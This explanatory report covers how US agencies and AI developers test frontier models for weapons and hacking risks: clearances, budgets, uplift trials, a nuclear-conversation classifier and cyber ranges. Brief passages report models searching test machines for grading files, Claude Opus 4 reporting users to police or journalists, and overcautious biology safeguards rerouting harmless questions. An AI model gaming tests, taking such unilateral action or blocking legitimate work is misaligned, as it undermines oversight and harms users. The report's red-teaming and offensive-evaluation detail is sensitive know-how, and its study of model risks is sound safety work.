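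Larch's engineers may need to help, since they know how to get the best performance from it. They need security clearances to see classified material. A government agency has to sponsor them, the background investigation can take months, and people who are not US citizens are generally ineligible. The citizenship requirement is awkward for AI companies, which employ many researchers from abroad. A company might have a few cleared employees who know what the government found but cannot explain it to the colleagues who have to fix the problem.

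For those colleagues, the testers can write a sanitised report, which leaves out the secrets. In it, they might say that Larch gives too much help with attacks on a certain type of water pump controller and recommend that the company's classifier block such requests, without revealing which answer matched a method known only to the NSA. The developer can act on this advice but cannot fully check it, and may have to send the next version back to the testers to find out whether the problem has gone.

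*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that much security testing needs no classified information. Testers may need clearances for narrower questions, such as whether a model could leak a specific secret.

### Nuclear secrets and trade secrets

Nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about how to design and make them. This information is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it. A clearance for other government secrets does not automatically give access to it.

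An NNSA physicist on loan to CAISI could not tell uncleared colleagues which of a model's answers about a bomb were right. Biden gave the job of testing models for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, not the institute. The NNSA had been working directly with Anthropic since early 2024, months before the company signed its agreement with the institute.

The law also creates a problem for the developer. If a model produced a correct weapon design, the company might have restricted nuclear information on its computers even if nobody had leaked it. Biden asked the Energy Department to say, after its tests, whether any steps were needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

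Companies also have secrets to protect. An unreleased model may be a developer's most valuable asset, and a copy without safeguards would be especially useful to a thief, who would not have to remove them. Federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but it does not stop foreign spies from stealing them. The Commerce Department's Inspector General found serious weaknesses in BIS's networks in 2024 and 2025. CAISI is a different part of the department, but the findings gave companies a reason to ask where it would keep their material.

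### Why a company might refuse

Egan and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the voluntary arrangements had worked so far but were uneven and could end. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to their main models. The documents that Google and xAI published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government, though the companies may still have shared some.

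One frontier developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on CBRN and explosives assessments because they were worried about liability and regulation. A company that learns from a government test that its model is dangerous may find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

Openness can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic disclosed that in tests, its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists when encouraged to take initiative. Critics attacked the company for this. Several competitors' models behaved similarly in later tests, but their makers had not drawn attention to it. A developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them can therefore seem to have a worse model than one that doesn't.

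Egan and colleagues recommended that the White House prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case cooperation broke down. The legal basis for such a plan was uncertain because Congress had let its authorisation of the Defense Production Act, the law behind BIS's reporting rule, lapse on 30 September 2025 and had not renewed it by 1 November.

### Agencies with other work to do

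CAISI also depends on the goodwill of other agencies, because it can invite their experts to a test but cannot order them to attend. These agencies have other duties. The NNSA's scientists maintain nuclear warheads, and the NSA intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks. The agencies also want to use AI themselves, and Biden's memorandum left each of them free to test models it was considering buying, so the same few people may be needed for both CAISI's tests and their own agency's.

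CAISI also has competing priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the unit: supporting the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, following the competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Weapons testing was not listed separately, though it could fall under secure deployment.

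### Money and staff

Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, although Egan and colleagues thought the amount committed might be closer to $6 million. A federal fund for modernising government technology added $10 million in July 2024. Agencies usually have to repay money from this fund within five years.

For fiscal 2026, Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by almost a third. Congress instead gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work the following year. CAISI's share was again $10 million, this time as a maximum ("up to" in the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in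 January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of the technology fund's loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Egan and colleagues estimate that an AI specialist costs the government about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 44 people, in addition to borrowed staff and guest researchers, if CAISI spent nothing on computing, travel or contracts.

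Egan and colleagues proposed giving CAISI a staff of 100 and a budget of $59.2 million, four times its existing one. The staff would include 10 specialists in hacking, 10 in biology and 10 people to deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The breakdown included no nuclear specialists, so CAISI would still have to leave nuclear work to the Energy Department.

More money would not entirely solve the hiring problem, because pay for most federal employees is capped. The best-paid post in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for work on its own evaluation team. FAS calculates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal limit, and senior researchers at least five times. It suggests that Commerce fund a research laboratory run by an outside organisation, which could pay more. Such laboratories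 have recently taken about 18 months to set up. Egan and colleagues also saw a place for outside laboratories but warned that classified work would limit what the government could hand over to them.

CAISI has still attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, but it has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process, while Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's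 director took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

### Expertise without authority

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that CAISI's lack of power is an advantage. Loesel (2026) wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* in response to reports that the White House might give the NSA and other agencies access to models before release. He feared that this would amount to requiring government approval, which officials could use to extract concessions. They might first ask for protection against cyberattacks and later object to a model's political opinions. Loesel pointed to China, where a requirement to register algorithms grew into a licensing system. He preferred a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models have significant new abilities.

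A civilian unit has practical advantages too. Companies can deal with one office instead of half a dozen, and most of their staff can talk to it without a security clearance. A foreign-born engineer may find it easier to discuss a model's faults with a standards institute than with an intelligence agency.

CAISI remained voluntary, but the government could still coerce companies through BIS's licensing power, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the tests seem to have hardly influenced the decision. Transformer complains that CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, yet nobody in the government or the companies is legally obliged to listen to them. Also in June, the administration stopped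 CAISI from publishing its assessments.

Like CAISI, UK AISI cannot regulate companies, but it appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since companies do not publish everything government testers tell them. Still, the British case suggests that a testing unit can have influence without legal power if senior officials want its advice.

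A law would at least make CAISI harder to sideline or abolish. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Giving it the power to block a release would be a much larger change, and could make companies more cautious about what they volunteered. They already had some reason for caution. CAISI and BIS answer to the same Secretary of Commerce, so a developer that lent CAISI a model without safeguards was showing the model's most dangerous abilities to the department that could restrict its export.

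## 2023 to 2026: judging whether a model helps build a weapon

The specialists whom CAISI borrowed still needed a way to find out whether a model helps people build weapons. Testers cannot run the most direct experiment, having people try to make a CBRN weapon with and without the model, so they use substitutes. From least to most realistic, they give the model an exam, ask experts to try to get dangerous answers from it, compare how well people solve problems with and without it, and make the same comparison for harmless laboratory work.

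Realistic tests are slow and expensive. The largest public laboratory study ran in the summer of 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, when companies were already selling newer models.

### Published biology and secret physics

Most knowledge about dangerous biology and chemistry is in journals and textbooks, so a university, company or non-profit can write test questions and mark the answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, wrote several of the tests that AI companies use. Because nuclear weapon design is secret by law, outsiders can test a model only on published physics, and the NNSA and its laboratories have to write and mark any questions about classified design.

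Biology posed a different problem because it was an open field and no single agency was in charge of it. In April 2024, Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a report on chemical and biological threats from AI. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office found that companies approached these threats differently and had "inconsistent access" to experts on them. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said the developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

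The office recommended that the government write test questions and decide which answers were unacceptably dangerous. It wanted agencies to agree on what to classify, and it suggested briefing companies' testers on specific threats once they had passed a background check or obtained a clearance. It also called for a standard way for outsiders to test models before release. The office noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research. The TRAINS taskforce, which Homeland Security joined that November, took on the job of developing tests jointly.

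### Exams for models

Knowledge tests are the easiest method to use. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can run one in a few hours, and every model gets the same questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models, including the company's own Beam, on four biology tests. In three of the tests, each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model scores only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

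| Test | Subject | Beam | Human experts (reference score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems with written answers | 37.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61% | 31% |

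All 13 models beat the experts on the human pathogen test, scoring from 48.3 to 61 per cent, so officials can no longer use it to decide which of these models deserves more attention. Comparing the models with humans also requires care, because on some tests the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields.

Newer tests let a model use software tools to work through a multi-step task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such systems have beaten the median expert at designing pieces of DNA and at automating laboratory work. These tests measure design on a computer, since nobody makes the DNA. They also give the model a chance to look for the answers. Reflection AI found that Beam and some other models searched the test computer for files that might reveal how the task was graded, but found nothing useful.

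A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, so a low score can reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the World-Class Biology questions, and its score rose to 39.8 per cent when the company left these out. Some tests measure refusals directly, including one introduced in *BioTIER* (2026) that checks whether models turn down dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones. The paper contrasts such tests with studies of human performance, which directly test whether AI would help an attacker. An exam has no user, so it cannot show whether someone with little training would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer.

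### Experts look for dangerous answers

In expert red-teaming, chemists, biologists or weapons specialists spend hours or days talking to a model. They follow up on its answers and try to get help it should not give. Companies can hire such experts for most chemical and biological work, but government experts may also know about past weapons programmes and secret intelligence.

Experts who red-team a model can find dangers that no exam covered. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming is useful for proving that a dangerous ability exists, but cannot establish whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public tools do. An expert knows what to ask and can discard wrong answers, so the model may seem more useful than it would be to a beginner.

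The results also depend on the testers' skill and patience. If one team finds nothing in a week, another might still find something in a month. Experts can disagree about the same material. When Gupta and colleagues had specialists mark written plans on an 11-point scale, they called in an extra marker whenever two scores differed by three or more points.

### Trials with a comparison group

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Assigning participants at random makes it less likely that one group is more talented. A company, university or non-profit can run a trial if it can pay participants and find experts to judge the results. Governments can add secret knowledge, but most trials do not need it.

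Small trials are hard to interpret. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, 20 with only the internet and 20 with a model as well. Two people in the first group succeed (10 per cent), and five in the second (25 per cent). The gain is 15 percentage points, and a newspaper could accurately report that the model more than doubled the success rate.

The uncertainty is larger than the gain. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between repeated trials, is:

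√(0.10 × 0.90 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.118

The standard error is 11.8 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 23 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about minus 8 to plus 38. The model might have slightly lowered people's chance of success or greatly raised it. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 25 points, which would at least rule out zero effect.

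The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in mid-2025 and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Grades on a detailed scale give more information than a count of successes, but one unusually able participant can still shift the average of a group that small.

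Three studies published in 2026 were much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biology problems solvable on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, studied written attack plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied people working in a laboratory. All three studies compared using AI with using the internet without AI.

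| Trial | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | About 5% accuracy without models, over 17% with them |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little relevant training | Attack plans in all four CBRN fields | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% completed the main tasks without models, 5.2% with them |

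### Problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Based on the percentages in the table, accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

The novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But on many tests the models did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that participants often failed to draw out the models' best answers or overruled good ones. Safeguards did little to stop participants, since 89.6 per cent of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

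Only ten of the study's 57 participants produced the results for six of its eight sets of problems, although each of the ten answered many questions. These ten had no scientific background and did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and usually did one longer task each. The models made no clear difference on one of the longer tasks, perhaps because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

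### Plans on paper

Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model before its release. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological weapons tests had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group planned with a search engine, another used the model, and a third planned with the search engine on one day and revised their work with the model on another. This design separated the model's help in starting a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then marked the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

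The researchers decided in advance that "material uplift" required scores to rise by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the scores for radiological weapons met this standard. For chemical weapons, the model improved some practical aspects of revised plans but not their science.

Specialists rated the model's teaching as good as an expert's in 19 to 69 per cent of the plans made with it, depending on the type of weapon. But the model gave no material uplift for three of the four types, so a model can explain a subject expertly without helping beginners make much better plans than they would with a search engine.

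After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters and reported that the revised model no longer exceeded the limits. The nuclear result covers only plans to smuggle nuclear material, not weapon design. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked.

### In the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues describe. The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory trying to learn the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease. They had no teacher or written instructions and had to choose their own materials. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block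 dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an effect from the models. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

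Other results pointed to modest help. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 per cent of them learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later calculation that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that an enormous effect was unlikely with these models and users, but it does not rule out a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things.

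Many readers took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations, focusing on one task that began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer.

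The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having made the first choice correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the 12 successes imply a success rate of about 41 per cent for the hands-on part.

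Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had often given bad advice on these choices and that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. If wrong advice stopped the novices, each improvement in the models could help the next group, but better advice may not help much if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill. The reanalysis cannot determine how much each contributed, because people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on people's inexperience to prevent it.

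The computer study and the laboratory study both relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, so they do not measure what a model released in late 2026 can do. Both also studied novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

Laboratory trials also have gaps. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not combine the steps into a complete project. Such trials also need a suitable laboratory, safety training, ethics board approval and months of work, so a government could not start one from scratch and get an answer within a few weeks of a model's release.

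### The NNSA and nuclear questions

No public study comparable to these exists for nuclear weapon design. The NNSA and Anthropic have done the main work in this area. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the two were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings.

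Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, announced in August 2025, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed warning signs that distinguish weapons development from energy, medicine or policy, in a form it could share with the company's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To avoid handing over users' real conversations, it tested the classifier on artificial ones it wrote from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA checked whether they were labelled correctly.

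The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent correctly. The test used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones produced an overall error rate of 3.8 per cent. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real use, and wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

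Real conversations proved harder to classify. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the company had switched it on.

The project let the NNSA improve a company's defences without revealing its own secrets, and Anthropic offered to share the method with other developers. But the classifier detects what a user asks about and does not measure how much the model knows. Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's error rates but not what the NNSA's red-teamers learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge, so outsiders have to trust the two organisations on that point.

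### Compared with what?

The result of an uplift trial depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In the 2026 trials, that group could use the internet but not AI, so the trials measured how much AI helps in total. This comparison is increasingly artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that appear above search results, and four people in the comparison group still reported using AI occasionally.

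Someone who cannot use a new model can often use an older one, so developers can argue for comparing a new model with those already available to show what its release adds. Reflection AI, for example, compared Beam's biology scores with those of 12 other open models. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than its earlier model, Mythos 5.

This baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. For example, 5 per cent of people might succeed at a task with the internet, 9 per cent with the first model, 13 per cent with the second and 17 per cent with the third. Each developer can call its contribution small because its model adds only four points, yet the success rate has more than tripled. Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that measuring risk relative to competitors could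 let the whole industry lower its standards over time.

The two baselines suit different decisions. A government can compare a model with the internet to work out how much more it should spend on detecting and surviving attacks. Comparing it with available models is more useful when officials are deciding whether to hold back a particular release, but they need to check what attackers can actually get, because a model behind working safeguards is less available than one whose weights are free to download.

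### How much uplift is too much?

Officials and developers also disagree about where to set the limit. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so a company can decide after the test whether its model has crossed the limit it wrote.

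Gupta and colleagues avoided this by setting numbers in advance, but they chose some of them through discussion with specialists. For example, a rise of 5% of the scale would not have counted as material. No calculation links that limit to a number of expected deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends wide safety margins because estimates for rare disasters are so uncertain.

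The same trial result can also lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove what. In the invented trial with 20 people in each group, a rule that restricts a model only after statistically significant uplift would allow its release, because the interval includes zero. A rule that allows release only if the trial rules out a gain of more than 10 points would block it, because the interval extends to 38. The first rule encourages developers to run small trials, which rarely find anything significant, while the second gives them a reason to pay for large ones.

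A strict rule can also hinder legitimate uses of biology. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed suspicious biology questions to a less capable model. Many of these questions were harmless, such as those from people asking about their laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

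### What developers now report

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic has recently judged its models to be above the lower level and below the higher one. In June 2026, it called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

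In November 2026, Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on chemical and biological risk as limited, although the model had beaten the human experts' scores on all four knowledge tests. The company cannot recall Beam if the rating proves wrong, because the model's weights are open.

Developers reached these conclusions themselves, and public evidence that governments checked them is uneven. The NNSA's year of work on Claude is the clearest case, but it concerned nuclear weapons. CAISI and UK AISI tested models and found weaknesses in companies' safeguards. Anthropic names UK AISI as an outside tester of Opus 5's hacking ability but presents the chemical and biological finding as its own assessment. Reflection AI's outside testers included the private companies Gray Swan and Irregular, which worked on attacks against the model and on hacking.

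In June 2026, the administration stopped the publication of CAISI's assessments, which might have shown how closely the government examined the biological findings. Executive Order 14409, from the same month, did not make up for this because it selects models for government testing only by their hacking ability.

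## 2025 to spring 2026: judging whether a model can hack

Hacking is easier to test than weapons work because a computer can check the result, such as whether a model retrieved a secret from a practice machine. Testers can also repeat the attempt the same afternoon. In biology, even a written plan may need a laboratory to check it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that UK AISI used a laboratory in a study of non-experts, who were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI than when they had only the internet.

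Unlike uplift trials, government hacking tests usually give the model a target and let it work alone. The scores therefore measure what a model could do for an attacker who gives it little more than an instruction.

### Challenges, known flaws and practice networks

The simplest method is the capture-the-flag challenge, which testers took from hacking competitions. They hide a short string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. UK AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) matches the levels to human experience. An apprentice task suits someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, and an expert task someone with at least ten. CAISI's main set has 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University.

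Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the published fix, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns partial credit for crashing V8 and the most credit for taking control of it. Such a test measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack on anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

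Finding unknown flaws is harder to score, because testers have no list of right answers. A specialist must confirm that each reported flaw is real, and nobody knows how many the model missed. Testers can avoid this problem by using software whose flaws they know but do not reveal to the model. In spring 2026, the security company XBOW reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With access to the source code, it missed 55 per cent fewer.

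A cyber range is a practice network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute turned to ranges after finding limits in isolated challenges. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

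Long chains are difficult even for a model that is good at every step. If a model succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Ranges therefore also test whether a model can detect and correct its own mistakes.

### How a run works

Testers connect the model to a program called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands on an isolated computer and sends back the output. The model reads the output and chooses its next command. This continues until the model succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit, which testers usually set in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

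CAISI and UK AISI test American models with the companies' classifiers switched off so that the scores reflect ability, though in CAISI's tests the models keep their trained refusals. CAISI downloads the weights of open Chinese models and runs them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set a model up correctly.

The two institutes count tokens differently. CAISI gives a model one million "weighted" tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads adds 23 per cent of its length, and all the text it reads, including repeats, adds another 2 per cent. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads one million new ones. Because it rereads its earlier work before each command, its total reading comes to 18.5 million:

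400,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 18,500,000 = 1,000,000

The model has used up CAISI's budget. UK AISI counts total tokens, so it would count the same run as 18.9 million, far above the 2.5 million it allows in many of its tests.

A scoring program checks whether the model submitted the right flag or how many steps of a range it completed. To combine different tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

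p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about a 91 per cent chance. CAISI also uses the method to estimate a model's score on a whole test from a sample of the test's tasks.

### Why the budget matters

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model, breaks into a practice machine in 30 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it fails five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), so it succeeds at least once in five attempts about 83 per cent of the time. A report could accurately give Larch's success rate as 30 or 83 per cent, depending on whether the test allowed one attempt or five.

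This calculation works for a single machine. If 30 per cent is an average over ten machines, and Larch always breaks into three of them and never into the other seven, five attempts on each machine still give a success rate of 30 per cent. Officials need the results for each task to know which case applies.

More attempts also cost more. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of runs of up to 50 million tokens at about $10. At that price, Larch's five attempts would cost $50, and each success would cost about $33 on average. Irregular, a company that worked on the study, proposed this "cost per success" as a guide to whether an attack is worth the money to an attacker.

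Testers can also use the budget for one longer attempt. In the same study, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model tested by July 2026 had finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

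The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In July 2026, the estimate for the best models was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of long runs, so the trend over the previous year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. A regulator who used the same small budget every year would underestimate both the newest models' abilities and the rate of progress.

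### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. To measure its hacking ability, US AISI (2024) used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past competitions. Under Trump, CAISI has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models, as his administration requested in its AI Action Plan.

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025), covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI repeated the DeepSeek scores that December when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)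 followed in July, and later that month CAISI (2026) published a joint test with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Published | Chinese model | Test | Its score | Best American score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's 285 challenges | 32%, estimated from a sample | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
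| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's 285 challenges | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Finished 7 of 10 attempts |

It is safest to compare scores within one report, because a model's score can change between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench on 8 July and 24 per cent two weeks later. An overall score can also obscure whether a model reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never reached that stage. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

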